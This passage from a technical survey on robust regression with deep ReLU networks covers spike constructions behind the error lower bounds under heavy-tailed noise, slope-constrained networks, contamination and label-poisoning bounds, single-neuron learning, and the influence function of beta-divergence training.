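
Each term needs its own argument. The proof for the approximation error is by contradiction. If networks could approximate every target more closely than (NL)^(−2γ), least squares would learn the targets from Gaussian data faster than any estimator can. The argument for the bias takes f₀ to be zero and the noise to be skewed, so the Huber loss pulls the network towards a nonzero constant of order τ^(1−p). The stochastic error needs a less obvious construction.

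### A wrong function with a lower training loss

Let f₀ be zero everywhere, so that Y is pure noise, and let S be much smaller than n. The noise equals +(n/S)^(1/p) with probability S/(2n), −(n/S)^(1/p) with the same probability, and zero otherwise. Its p-th moment is (S/n) × (n/S) = 1, the largest value allowed. About S of the n observations are outliers, and the rest have no noise.

With n = 10,000, S = 100 and p = 2, about 100 observations have noise of +10 or −10. Under squared loss, a²/2, the true function has zero loss at the roughly 9,900 clean observations and a loss of 50 at each outlier, for a total of about 5,000.

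Now consider a function with a very narrow spike at each outlier, rising to +1 or falling to −1 to match the sign of the noise. Each outlier's residual shrinks from 10 to 9 and its loss from 50 to 40.5, which saves 950 in total. Suppose that between the spikes this function sits at a wrong constant u instead of zero. Each clean observation then costs u²/2. The function still has a lower training loss than the truth as long as

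9,900 × u²/2 < 950,

or u < 0.44. The spikes take up almost no space, so the L₂ error is about u.

The Huber loss with τ = 2 is 18 for a residual of 10 and 16 for a residual of 9. Moving the function closer to the outliers therefore reduces the loss by only 2 per outlier, or 200 in total, and the largest u falls to 0.20. Clipping reduces how much error elsewhere this reduction can offset, but the function can still move towards the outliers.

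A network that can make more spikes can be further from the truth. In the next table, n is still 10,000 and p is 2, and the outliers get smaller as they get more common, which keeps the variance at 1.

| Number of spikes S | Size of each outlier | Largest u, squared loss | Largest u, Huber with τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

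More data reduces the largest u more under the Huber loss than under squared loss. With a million observations and 100 spikes, the outliers have size 100, and the largest u is 0.14 under squared loss and 0.02 under the Huber loss. This hundredfold increase in data has divided the largest u by about 3 under squared loss and by 10 under the Huber loss.

In general, u can be of order √((S/n) × min((n/S)^(1/p), τ)). If a network can make S = (NL)² spikes, then S/n = s² and this expression becomes min(s√τ, s^(1−1/p)), which is the stochastic error in the theorems.

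### How many spikes a network can make

To show that networks can make this many spikes, Fan and colleagues divide the unit cube into about (NL)² equal cells and pick one point in each. They prove that a ReLU network with depth of order L and width of order N can take any prescribed pattern of +1 and −1 at these points, while staying at u everywhere except in a tiny neighbourhood of each point and in thin strips between the cells. Narrower spikes require a deeper network, but the depth grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the half-width of a spike. For example, reducing Δ from a thousandth to a millionth doubles the depth. The network can also be made wider instead of deeper.

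Real outliers fall at random, so some share a cell. If 100 of them fall into 100 cells, about 37 will be alone in their cells. Making spikes only at these 37 lowers the largest u under squared loss from 0.44 to about 0.27. This changes the constant in the bound but not its order.

A network with ten layers of ten neurons has roughly 1,000 weights, yet by the theorem it can produce on the order of 10,000 spikes. The construction packs many values into the binary digits of a single weight, and later layers extract them. In the general version, some weights grow exponentially with the depth and width, but Fan and colleagues argue that limiting the size of the weights would not prevent the problem. In a special case, a network of width of order N and depth of order log N can fit about N² evenly spaced points with no weight larger than 1.

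A newer result makes it even less likely that small weights would help. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that networks with bounded weights can approximate smooth functions with an error of order (NL)^(−2γ) or slightly better, for any combination of depth and width. The theorem covers smooth targets, not spikes, but it means that bounding the weights leaves the network class about as rich as before. Small weights can still produce steep functions because slopes multiply across layers. If each layer sums two copies of the same neuron with weights of 1, the slope doubles with each layer and grows 1,024-fold over ten layers.

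### Near-minimisers and worst-case noise

The wrong function has a lower training loss than the truth, but a third function, which has the same spikes and returns to zero between them, has a lower loss than both. In the example with 100 outliers, its average squared loss is 0.405, while the truth and the wrong function (with u = 0.44) both average 0.5. If the network can make all the spikes, any exact minimiser must equal zero at every clean observation. A result in the same paper relating training error to error on new inputs then limits the minimiser's L₂ error to about the order of s, no worse than under sub-Gaussian noise.

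The theorems therefore prove only that a bad near-minimiser exists, not that the minimiser itself is bad. The extra training loss they allow is of the order of the squared L₂ error. Fan and colleagues believe that this limitation comes from their proof technique. The lower bound still matches the upper bound, which also covers every network within that margin of the minimum. Neither bound determines which of these networks gradient descent reaches, and the construction does not imply that ordinary training would produce dozens of needle-like spikes together with a shared offset.

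The theorems also don't cover model selection on held-out data, which would detect the wrong function in this example. On 10,000 new observations, its spikes would miss the new outliers, and its total squared loss would exceed the true function's by about 960, give or take 44.

The noise is also a worst case. Its distribution depends on n and on the size of the network, and the size and frequency of its outliers are chosen to do the most damage. Such a lower bound does not prove that any one fixed distribution, like that of insurance claims, slows training at every sample size.

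For some simpler function classes, even the exact minimiser is provably bad. Han and Wellner (2017), in *Convergence rates of least squares regression estimators with heavy-tailed errors*, consider functions that equal 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere, excluding the shortest intervals. Suppose again that f₀ is zero, n is 10,000 and p is 2, so that the largest error may be about 100. A function that equals 1 at this observation reduces the squared loss there by 99.5 and adds 0.5 at each clean observation in the same interval. The interval can contain almost 200 clean observations, or 2% of the data, and the function will still have a lower loss than the truth. Its L₂ error is then about √0.02, or 0.14. Because the class contains no very short intervals, least squares cannot fit the outlier without also fitting the clean observations around it badly.

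### Least squares over smooth functions

Han and Wellner also prove a general rate for least squares when the noise is independent of the inputs. It depends on the complexity of the function class, measured by how many functions one needs to approximate every member to a given accuracy. For a class as complex as the functions of dimension-adjusted smoothness γ, with γ > 1/2, the rate is the slower of

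n^(−γ/(2γ+1)) and n^(−(1−1/p)/2).

The first is the rate under Gaussian noise and the second comes from the outliers. Least squares keeps the Gaussian rate if the noise has at least 1 + 2γ moments, which is 3 for γ = 1 and 11 for γ = 5. Simpler classes need more moments because their Gaussian rate is faster, so the outlier term exceeds it more easily.

An argument based on complexity alone cannot prove a faster rate, because some equally complex classes contain functions with jumps, like the intervals above. However, the slow rate is a weakness of least squares, not of the data. Han and Wellner show that, in the same classes, minimising the absolute loss achieves the Gaussian rate if the noise has median zero, a finite first moment and a sufficiently smooth density.

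Least squares does much better if every function in the class is smooth. Kuchibhotla and Patra (2019), in *On Least Squares Estimation Under Heteroscedastic and Heavy-Tailed Errors*, study least squares over a Hölder class, a set of functions with bounded derivatives up to a given order. For γ > 1/2 it reaches the Gaussian rate if

p ≥ 2 + (2γ − 1)/(2γ² + 1).

The formula gives 2.33 moments for γ = 1 and 2.18 for γ = 5, and it never exceeds 2.37. With γ = 1 and three finite moments, least squares over smooth functions converges at n^(−1/3), while least-squares networks can do no better than n^(−1/4) and adaptive Huber networks no better than n^(−2/7). The noise and the target can be the same in all three cases, but the fits choose from different sets of functions, and the two network fits also use different losses.

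Smoothness helps because a smooth function, like a linear one, cannot move toward an outlier without also moving away from the clean observations around it. Suppose there are n = 10,000 observations of one input variable between 0 and 1, and the fitted function's slope cannot exceed 1. The narrowest spike of height h then has a base of width 2h. It reduces the squared loss at an outlier of size 10 by about 10h, but adds about 10,000h³/3 at the clean observations nearby. The spike lowers the total loss only if h is below about 0.055, so its L₂ error is at most about 0.01. A ReLU network can make a spike of height 1 at the same outlier without changing the fit at any other observation.

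Kuchibhotla and Patra turn this into a general measure. Take all functions in the class within L₂ distance δ of f₀, and record at each input how far any of them departs from f₀. If the typical size of this envelope shrinks like δ^η, then η = 1 describes the smoothest classes and η = 0 describes classes whose members can spike anywhere. For classes about as simple as a network of fixed size, and noise with only a finite variance, they prove that least squares converges at least as fast as

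n^(−1/(2(2−η))).

The rate is n^(−1/2) for η = 1 and n^(−1/4) for η = 0. A lower bound that matches up to logarithms shows that some classes can do no better. Its noise distribution stays the same as n grows, which avoids one weakness of the spike construction for networks, but it guarantees the slow rate only with probability 1/10.

The same measure explains the gap between linear models and networks under infinite-variance noise. For the simplest classes and p between 1 and 2, Ding and colleagues prove rates with exponent (1 − 1/p)/(2 − η). The ability to fit isolated points lowers η from 1 to 0, which halves the exponent.

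These results all require some control over how the noise depends on the inputs. Han and Wellner construct a linear regression with a single heavy-tailed input, where the noise is plus or minus that input and least squares can be made to converge arbitrarily slowly. Kuchibhotla and Patra rule this out by requiring the noise variance to stay below a fixed bound at every input, and the network theorems make a similar assumption.

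Smoothness restores the convergence rate, but large errors remain more likely than under light-tailed noise. In the theorems of Kuchibhotla and Patra, the chance that the error exceeds its usual size by a factor D falls only like D^(−p), whereas under sub-Gaussian noise it falls exponentially. Mollenhauer, Mücke and colleagues find the same pattern in kernel ridge regression, which adds a penalty on rough functions to the squared loss (*Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal*, 2025). If the noise has at least three finite moments, the method converges as fast as under light-tailed noise, and the analyst can set the penalty without knowing the number of moments. However, a Gaussian-type bound with failure probability δ applies only once n is of the order of δ^(−2/(q−2)), where q is the number of finite moments. For δ = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms,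 this means a million observations with three moments and a thousand with four.

### Limiting the slope of the network

To prevent such spikes, Fan and colleagues suggest training by least squares over networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, meaning that no slope exceeds some fixed C. They expect such a network to reach the Gaussian rate for smooth targets if the noise has at least 2 + d moments, where d is the number of inputs. This requires networks with bounded slopes to approximate smooth functions about as well as unrestricted ones, which they did not prove.

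Even if that holds, the protection weakens as the number of inputs grows. In one dimension, a spike of height 0.5 and slope 1 covers the whole unit interval. In ten dimensions it fills only about 0.25% of the unit cube, so it affects few other observations. Ten inputs would require a finite moment of order 12, whereas order 2.37 always suffices for least squares over a Hölder class with γ > 1/2. A slope limit bounds only the first derivative, but functions in such a class have more bounded derivatives as the number of inputs grows.

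The constraint is also hard to impose. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known. Engineers instead multiply the norms of the weight matrices, which gives an upper bound on the slope that can be far too high. For example, the function 1/2 − |x − 1/2| has slopes of +1 and −1, but its standard two-neuron ReLU form gives a product of 2. Applying the function ten times leaves the steepest slope at 1 but raises the product to 1,024. Limiting every layer's norm to 1 keeps the slope at or below 1, but it is too strict, because a ReLU network then cannot represent even |x|.

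Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, use a tighter product. It takes into account that two neurons with exactly opposite inputs are never active together, and it gives the correct value of 1 in this example, however many times the function is applied. They prove that networks of fixed width, with this product held fixed, can approximate sufficiently smooth functions with an error of order L^(−γ), up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds of this type for deep networks did not improve as the network grew.

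Without the constraint, the corresponding error is L^(−2γ), so the constrained network needs roughly the square of the unconstrained network's depth to reach the same error. For γ = 1, an approximation error of about 0.01 takes a depth of order 10 without the constraint and 100 with it. This compares two guarantees, and a better construction might narrow the gap. A lemma in *Knowledge Transfer for Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) also shows that ReLU networks with bounded slopes can approximate smooth functions, which supports the view that bounded slopes and accurate approximation are compatible.

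There is reason to expect some loss from the norm constraint. Shi and colleagues explain that the usual efficient constructions rely on very steep transitions between cells, repeated sawtooth functions and packing values into binary digits. In all three, the product of norms grows without limit as the accuracy improves. The spike construction also uses steep transitions and packed values. The constraint therefore rules out some of the techniques that make deep networks efficient, along with those used to fit isolated outliers.

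The loss in approximation need not slow learning. Shi and colleagues add the product of norms as a penalty to the squared loss and prove that the network reaches the optimal rate n^(−γ/(2γ+1)), up to a logarithmic factor, while its expected Lipschitz constant stays bounded. The constrained network has to be deeper, so the penalty presumably also limits how much noise the extra layers can fit. In their simulations, the penalised networks were about as accurate as unpenalised ones and less sensitive to input changes.

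This largely answers the approximation question that Fan and colleagues raised, but it does not complete their argument. Shi and colleagues apply their bounds to errors in the inputs, such as estimated features and adversarial changes, but not to extreme outputs. Someone still has to prove that the penalised network keeps its rate when the noise has only a few finite moments. Until then, the Huber and quantile losses have the stronger guarantees for heavy-tailed outputs, even though they do not prevent the network from producing spikes.

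## Theorems on regression with a corrupted fraction of labels

Contamination, unlike heavy-tailed noise, leaves some error that no amount of data can remove. Suppose 5% of the labels come from an arbitrary source and the rest have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. An adversary can choose the corrupted 5% so that data from the function f₀ = 0 have exactly the same distribution as data from f₀ = 0.13. No method can distinguish the two cases, so in at least one of them its typical error is at least about 0.066.

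When the clean noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this unavoidable error is generally of order εσ. This is smaller than the error of order σ√ε that remains when we know only that the noise has finite variance, because distant outliers are easy to recognise under Gaussian noise.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model*, combine this floor with the ordinary error of learning a smooth function. Their inputs lie on an even grid, and each response has probability ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution. If γ is the smoothness of f₀ divided by the number of inputs, the best guaranteed squared L₂ error is of order

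n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)) + ε².

The first term is the usual statistical error, and the second is the error added by contamination. Du and colleagues prove that no method can do better and that simple methods achieve an error of this order for ε up to 1/4.

Ignoring constants, the terms for γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05 are 1/√n and 0.0025. They are equal at n = 160,000. Beyond that, more data can at most halve their sum, from 0.005 to 0.0025. The table gives this crossover for other cases.

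| Corrupted share ε | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 trillion | 100 million | 1 million |
| 5% | 1.3 billion | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |

For functions of smoothness up to 1, dividing the inputs into bins and taking the median response in each is enough. With two inputs and smoothness 1, the 160,000 observations form a 400 × 400 grid, and the theory requires about 20 × 20 bins. Each bin holds 400 responses, of which about 20 are corrupted. If all 20 are enormous, the median moves to the 52.6th percentile of the clean responses, which is 0.066 too high. The median's random error is about as large. Averaging responses clipped at ±10 would instead shift the estimate by about 0.5 where f₀ = 0. For smoother functions, Du and colleagues apply a standard smoothing method to the medians.

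### Lipschitz losses and malicious labels

Bins are impractical with many inputs, since dividing each of ten inputs into twenty intervals would make about 10 trillion bins. In *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems when malicious outliers*, Chinot (2019) proves that M-estimation can reach a similar guarantee without bins.

Let λ again be the steepest slope of the loss (τ for the Huber loss), and let f* now be the function in the class with the lowest expected loss on clean data. With high probability, the L₂ distance between the fitted function and f* is at most of order

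r + Aλε,

where r is the error bound on clean data and A is a constant that depends mainly on the noise. The corrupted labels leave the order of the error unchanged as long as ε is below r/(Aλ). If r = 0.1 and Aλ = 2, the method tolerates 5% of malicious labels. The clean noise can be heavy-tailed, and one of Chinot's examples uses Cauchy noise.

The result follows from a limit on the effect of each corrupted label. A function at distance u from f* has an expected loss on clean data at least u²/A higher than that of f*. A corrupted label can offset at most λ times the gap between the two functions at that input. If the gap is typically about u, all the corrupted labels together offset at most λεu. Training can therefore select the wrong function over f* only if u²/A ≤ λεu, which means u ≤ Aλε. Under squared loss, a single corrupted label can offset any amount, so this argument does not apply.

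The contamination term grows with the Huber threshold τ. This conflicts with the advice for skewed heavy-tailed noise, where the best threshold grows with the sample size. If the noise has two finite moments and a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the clipping bias is of order 1/τ and the contamination term is of order τε. They balance at τ = 1/√ε, giving an error of order √ε. With 1% of the labels corrupted, τ should stay near 10 however large the sample becomes.

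### Do ReLU networks meet the conditions?

The next table compares Chinot's conditions with the ReLU networks of the earlier theorems, which have a fixed size and outputs truncated at ±M.

| Condition | ReLU networks of fixed size |
|---|---|
| Convex loss with bounded slope | Met by the absolute, Huber and quantile losses |
| Functions sub-Gaussian, or bounded near f* | Bounded, but not sub-Gaussian |
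| Expected loss rises by at least u²/A at distance u | Depends on the noise, the threshold and the target |
| Clean pairs independent, all inputs from one distribution | Depends on the data |
| Convex class of functions | Not met |

Networks don't satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition because a narrow spike can be much higher than its L₂ norm. But boundedness is enough, and the error bound r already accounts for these spikes.

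The third condition, called a local Bernstein condition, holds if the network class contains the target, the clean noise usually stays below τ/2 and the threshold τ is at least 4M. These requirements can make the guarantee weak. In the earlier rent example, the threshold was 6,000 euros. If 90% of the clean errors are below 3,000 euros, A is about 2.2, and corrupting 5% of the labels adds about 660 euros to the bound.

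Of the conditions in Chinot's theorem, convexity is the one that networks of fixed size clearly fail. A class is convex if it contains the average of any two of its members. The functions max(0, x) and max(0, −x) each need one neuron, but their average, |x|/2, needs two. The theorem therefore does not apply to networks of fixed size. It can apply to networks with one hidden layer, unlimited width and a bound on the total size of their weights, because these form a convex class.

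The straight-line argument of Ding and colleagues may offer a way around this obstacle, because it allows the functions on the line to lie outside the network class. However, the argument would still need to be extended from heavy-tailed noise to malicious labels.

### When the Huber loss gains nothing

Bounds with unspecified constants do not determine whether the Huber loss beats squared loss on a particular kind of contaminated data. Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance in the Presence of Outliers*, calculate the errors exactly for a linear model. The inputs are Gaussian, and the numbers of observations and input variables grow in a fixed ratio. Clean responses equal a linear signal plus Gaussian noise. In the main case, the outliers contain only Gaussian noise, with a different variance. The fits penalise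 large weights, with the penalty strength and the Huber threshold set to minimise the error on new data with the same share of outliers.

One example has ten observations per input, 30% of the responses are outliers, and the clean noise has variance 1. When the outliers' variance is below 1, the best Huber threshold is infinite, so Huber regression becomes least squares. Across the mapped cases, the Huber loss has a clear advantage over least squares only if the outliers are much noisier than the clean data and neither very rare nor dominant. For rare and very noisy outliers, the advantage shrinks as the number of observations per input grows.

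The test data favour least squares here. Because 30% of responses contain no signal, the average response at any input is 70% of the true signal, and least squares estimates that average. Measured against the true signal, the weights from the squared, absolute and Huber losses all have the right direction but are too small, even with unlimited data. For unpenalised least squares, the formulas give a limiting squared error of ε², or 9% of the signal's variance. Tuning can correct the size of the weights only with clean validation data or prior knowledge of the right size.

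### Who chooses the corrupted points

So far the adversary has chosen the values of the bad labels but not which labels are bad. Typing errors scattered through a rent survey fit this description. But if one office recorded every rent in its district wrongly, the errors would all fall in one part of the input space, and data from the other districts would provide little information about the true rents in that district.

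Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, prove results for linear regression when the true predictions lie between −R and R. The unavoidable squared error is of order ε²σ² if the corrupted positions are random and εR² if the adversary chooses them. For ε = 0.05, σ = 1 and R = 10, these are 0.0025 and 5, ignoring constant factors.

The proof requires only one input variable, which equals 1 for 5% of the observations and 0 for the rest. The slope is either R or −R. Only the observations with input 1 contain information about the slope, so an adversary who corrupts exactly those labels hides its sign completely. An adversary who can change inputs as well as labels can do similar damage even if the corrupted observations are chosen at random, by changing inputs from 0 to 1 and giving those observations misleading labels.

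For flexible functions, Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, prove that an attacker who chooses the positions can force a squared error of order

ε^((d+2)/(d+1)) + n^(−2/(d+2)),

where d is the number of inputs and f₀ has a bounded slope. For ε = 0.05, the first term is 0.011 with one input, 0.018 with two and 0.038 with ten. Under random corruption it would be 0.0025 in every case.

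A rough calculation explains the exponent. The attacker tries to hide a bump of height h, whose radius must be about h because the slope is bounded. The bump covers a fraction h^d of the data, and hiding it among noise of size 1 requires corrupting a fraction of about h of the labels there. The attacker therefore corrupts a fraction ε = h^(d+1) of all labels, and the bump contributes h² × h^d to the squared error. With two inputs, the attacker corrupts about 37% of the labels in 14% of the input space and none elsewhere.

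Zhao and Wan analyse a Huber estimate that uses only nearby observations and can fail where corrupted labels form a local majority. They correct it by replacing the fitted function with the closest one whose slope stays within a fixed limit, which an ordinary ReLU network does not have. Reliable estimates around the attacked region then correct those inside it, and the resulting estimate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

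Some M-estimators can perform poorly even when the corrupted labels are at random positions. Chen and colleagues construct a linear regression problem in which minimising any convex loss leaves a squared error of at least order ε³Rσ. With ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, this exceeds the unavoidable squared error of 0.0025 once R is above 20. This does not contradict Chinot's theorem, whose constants can grow with R. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by alternating between fitting least squares and reweighting the observations. With enough data, their method's error is close to εσ and does not depend on R.

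### Comparing distributions instead of residuals

The damage from chosen positions looks large partly because squared error gives great weight to a huge mistake at 5% of the inputs. Alquier and Gerber (2020), in *Universal Robust Regression via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, use a bounded measure of error. It relies on a kernel k, a similarity score between two observations that never exceeds 1. The maximum mean discrepancy D between distributions P and Q satisfies

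D² = E k(Z, Z′) + E k(V, V′) − 2 E k(Z, V),

where E denotes an average, Z and Z′ are independent draws from P, and V and V′ are independent draws from Q. With a suitable kernel, D is zero only if the distributions are identical.

The analyst specifies a full distribution for Y at each X, such as a Gaussian centred on f(X). The method then chooses the parameters that make D as small as possible between the observed data and the data the model would generate at the same inputs. If an adversary changes any share ε of the responses, the expected distance between the fitted model and the clean distribution is at most

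4ε + approximation error + 2/√n.

Because the kernel is bounded, changing a share ε of the data shifts their distribution by at most 2ε. This shift appears twice in the proof. With 5% corruption and 10,000 observations, the bound is 0.22 plus the approximation error, on a scale from 0 to 2.

This bound holds for any noise, any model size and any choice of corrupted positions, so f could be a deep network. But it covers only the inputs in the sample, and a model can satisfy it while being completely wrong at 5% of them. The bound therefore does not contradict the impossibility results of Chen and colleagues. Guarantees for new inputs need further conditions on the kernel.

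The objective is also hard to minimize, because it compares all pairs of observations, which in general limits the method to a few thousand, and typically has several local minima. Alquier and Gerber therefore propose a faster version that uses each observation once. With Gaussian noise of known variance and a Gaussian kernel of width h, its loss for a residual r is a constant minus a multiple of exp(−r²/(2(σ² + h²))), so the method becomes M-estimation with a redescending loss. The faster version has a bounded influence function, but the 4ε bound does not cover it.

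### Bounds for deep networks

In *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks*, Juntong Chen (2023) proves a contamination bound for deep networks chosen by an unusual estimator. For every pair of candidate networks f and g, the estimator counts the observations that g fits better than f and subtracts the number expected if f were true. It then selects the f whose largest excess over all g is smallest. An outlier, however extreme, changes each count by at most one.

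The clean noise must be Gaussian with a known variance. If the bound is small enough to be informative, the average absolute error is at most of order

σ(ε + NL/√n) + A,

where A is now the approximation error and logarithms are left out. For smooth targets and a suitable network size, this becomes n^(−γ/(2γ+1)) + ε, which has the same crossover points as the bound of Du and colleagues. Networks also adapt to targets made of simpler functions, which bins cannot do. The result even allows corrupted inputs, which Shen and colleagues had listed as an open problem for deep regression in 2021.

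The theorem's explicit constants are so large that, for a network with ten inputs, depth 5 and width 20, the bound becomes informative only at about 29 billion observations. Searching over all pairs of networks is also impractical.

There seems to be no comparable error bound for a deep network of fixed size trained with the Huber loss or another standard robust loss on arbitrarily corrupted labels. For contaminated data, Ghosh and Jana prove guarantees about influence and breakdown, but not about the distance to f₀.

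In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) draw a network's weights at random from all settings that fit every training label, including the corrupted ones, to within a small tolerance. They assume that a much smaller network can represent f₀ and that the clean labels have no noise. An adversary who has seen the inputs shifts a fraction ε of the labels by a bounded amount.

For networks whose depth grows with the sample size, the probability that a prediction misses f₀ by more than the tolerance is at most of order Nε, where N is the width and ε is the corrupted fraction, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the small network. With N = 20, Nε is 0.02 at 0.1% corruption, but it reaches 1 at 5%, which makes the bound useless.

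The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network so that it fits the corrupted labels and remains correct almost everywhere else. A very large set of weight settings for the big network computes nearly the same function, so a randomly drawn setting is unlikely to generalise badly. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that this way of choosing weights is unrealistic.

### A single neuron

Most of these theorems assume that we can find the best function in the class. This is already difficult for a single ReLU neuron, the function max(0, w·x + b) with weights w and a constant b. The 2020 paper *Provable Training of a ReLU Gate with an Iterative Non-Gradient Algorithm* gives one method for the case where b = 0 and an attacker can shift randomly selected labels by at most a known amount θ. A label above θ must then come from an input where the neuron's output is positive. The neuron is linear on such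 inputs, so linear regression on the observations with labels above θ gives weights close to the true ones.

*ReLU Regression with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos, 2021) studies the case where an adversary may change each label by any amount with probability at most η < 1/2, and the other labels are exact. Its efficient algorithm recovers the weights exactly if the inputs are sufficiently spread out. This is consistent with the floor of order εσ, because σ is zero here.

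If the adversary also chooses which labels to corrupt, the guarantees become weaker. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm whose squared error on the corrupted data is within a constant factor of the lowest that any single neuron can achieve. That lowest error can itself be large. For example, if 5% of the labels are off by 10, the true neuron has a squared error of 5. Some assumption about the inputs is also necessary. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) notes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm achieves a constant factor for all input distributions, even if the inputs are bounded.

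The constant b makes the problem harder still, because a very negative b leaves the neuron inactive on almost all inputs. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (Guo and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the first efficient algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee for every b when the inputs are Gaussian. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can achieve such a guarantee for every b if it uses the labels only through averages of Y multiplied by a function of X. Gradient descent on squared loss uses labels in essentially this way, so it may fail to learn a single neuron from corrupted labels even when another efficient algorithm can.

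## Influence functions and breakdown points of divergence-based training

Huber's loss is built from a rule for how strongly a residual can influence the fit, whereas divergence-based training arrives at such a rule indirectly. The analyst specifies a probability model for clean data, chooses a measure of distance between distributions, and trains the network to minimize the distance between the model and the observed data. Ghosh and Jana apply this approach to regression networks in a method called rRNet. They prove that its influence function is bounded and state a theorem that gives it a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible value.

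### The β-divergence loss

Their measure of distance is the β-divergence, also known as the density power divergence. If g is the density of the data and f is the density under the model, then for β > 0 it equals

∫ { f^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) f^β g + (1/β) g^(1+β) } dy.

The divergence is zero only when f and g agree. The last term does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The middle term contains the mean of f^β under the data distribution g, which a sample average can approximate without estimating g itself.

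Suppose the clean noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. An observation with residual r then has model density exp(−r²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)), and the integral of f^(1+β) is (σ√(2π))^(−β)/√(1+β). Substituting both gives the training loss

(σ√(2π))^(−β) × { 1/√(1+β) − ((1+β)/β) × average of exp(−βr²/2σ²) } + 1/β.

As β approaches 0, f^β approaches 1 + β log f. The constants cancel and the loss becomes the average of −log f, which is log(σ√(2π)) plus the average of r²/(2σ²). Only the second term depends on the network, so β = 0 gives least squares. At the other end, β = 1, the divergence is the integral of (f − g)².

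For β > 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to a prediction is proportional to r × exp(−βr²/2σ²). The loss therefore multiplies each observation's least-squares pull, r, by the exponential weight. The table compares the pulls in units of σ.

| Residual | Squared loss | Huber, τ = 1.345σ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 2σ | 2 | 1.345 | 1.64 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
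| 3σ | 3 | 1.345 | 1.91 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 5σ | 5 | 1.345 | 1.43 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

The loss is redescending, like Tukey's biweight. The influence of a residual r peaks at r = σ/√β and then decreases toward zero without reaching it. For a fixed σ, the loss has the same form as the fast version of Alquier and Gerber's method, with β = σ²/(σ² + h²) for a Gaussian kernel of width h.

The weights depend on σ as much as on β. With β = 0.5, a residual of 5 has a weight of 0.002 if σ is 1 and 0.78 if σ is 5. Training therefore has to estimate σ along with the network. Writing w for the weights and setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

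σ² = Σwr² / (Σw − nβ/(1+β)^(3/2)).

This is a weighted variance, and the subtracted term corrects for the downweighting of clean observations. Ghosh and Jana print the term with β/(1+β) instead, which would overestimate the variance of clean data by about 16% at β = 0.5. The error does not affect their experiments, which minimise the loss numerically.

### How the algorithm works and where it can get stuck

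The algorithm starts from random network weights and sets σ to 1.4826 times the median distance of the initial residuals from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes this estimate of σ correct for Gaussian data. The algorithm then trains the network for 100 passes through the data with σ fixed, using Adam, a standard variant of stochastic gradient descent. Next, it fixes the network and finds the σ that minimises the loss, subject to a lower limit σ₀, which is 0.001 in the experiments. It repeats these two steps until the loss no longer falls appreciably.

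The convergence theorem requires every network update to reduce the loss by at least a constant times the squared length of the step, and every σ update to be exact. Under these conditions, the loss never rises, it converges to a finite value, and any point at which the weights and σ settle is stationary. The theorem does not rule out weights that grow forever without settling.

It is less clear whether real training meets the first requirement. The proof that plain gradient steps meet it assumes that some parabola touches the loss from above at the current weights. This holds for smooth activations but fails at a kink shaped like |w|. The loss of a ReLU network can have such kinks, for instance where switching a neuron on moves a prediction away from its label. Ghosh and Jana expect the result to hold on average for Adam under further conditions, but they leave the proof for later work.

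A stationary point can also be a bad fit. Suppose f₀ is close to 0 for 90% of the observations and equals 10 for the rest (the peak), with noise of standard deviation 1. An untrained network that predicts roughly 0 everywhere has small residuals on the flat part and residuals of about 10 on the peak. The peak has little effect on the median, so the starting σ is about 1.1. With β = 0.5, the peak observations have weights below 10⁻⁸, so training effectively excludes them even though they are all correct. With β = 0.1, their weights are about 0.02, so each has a pull of about 0.2 and the network can still learn the peak.

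The σ update prevents the algorithm from settling on a fit that ignores nearly all the data, because increasing σ always lowers the loss when the average weight is below β/(1+β)^(3/2), which is 0.27 for β = 0.5. The algorithm can still ignore a minority of the data. Rusiecki's trimming algorithm reduces this risk by training with least squares first, although large outliers can distort that starting point too.

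### The influence function of a network

To find the influence function, Ghosh and Jana move a tiny share of the distribution of Y at one training input xᵢ to an arbitrary value. Let r be the distance from the prediction at xᵢ to that value. With Gaussian noise, their formula for the resulting change in the prediction at another input x simplifies to

(1+β)^(3/2) × r exp(−βr²/2σ²) × H(x, xᵢ).

The factor H measures how closely the network's weights link the two predictions. In linear regression, it is the usual leverage. When β = 0, the formula becomes r × H, so a single response can move the predictions without limit. For any β > 0, the effect is bounded and shrinks for distant outliers.

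The largest effect occurs at r = σ/√β and equals about 0.61σH(1+β)^(3/2)/√β. This bound is smallest at β = 0.5 and increases for larger β. Raising β above 0.5 still suppresses distant outliers more strongly, but moderate ones can do slightly more harm, partly because the clean observations also lose weight.

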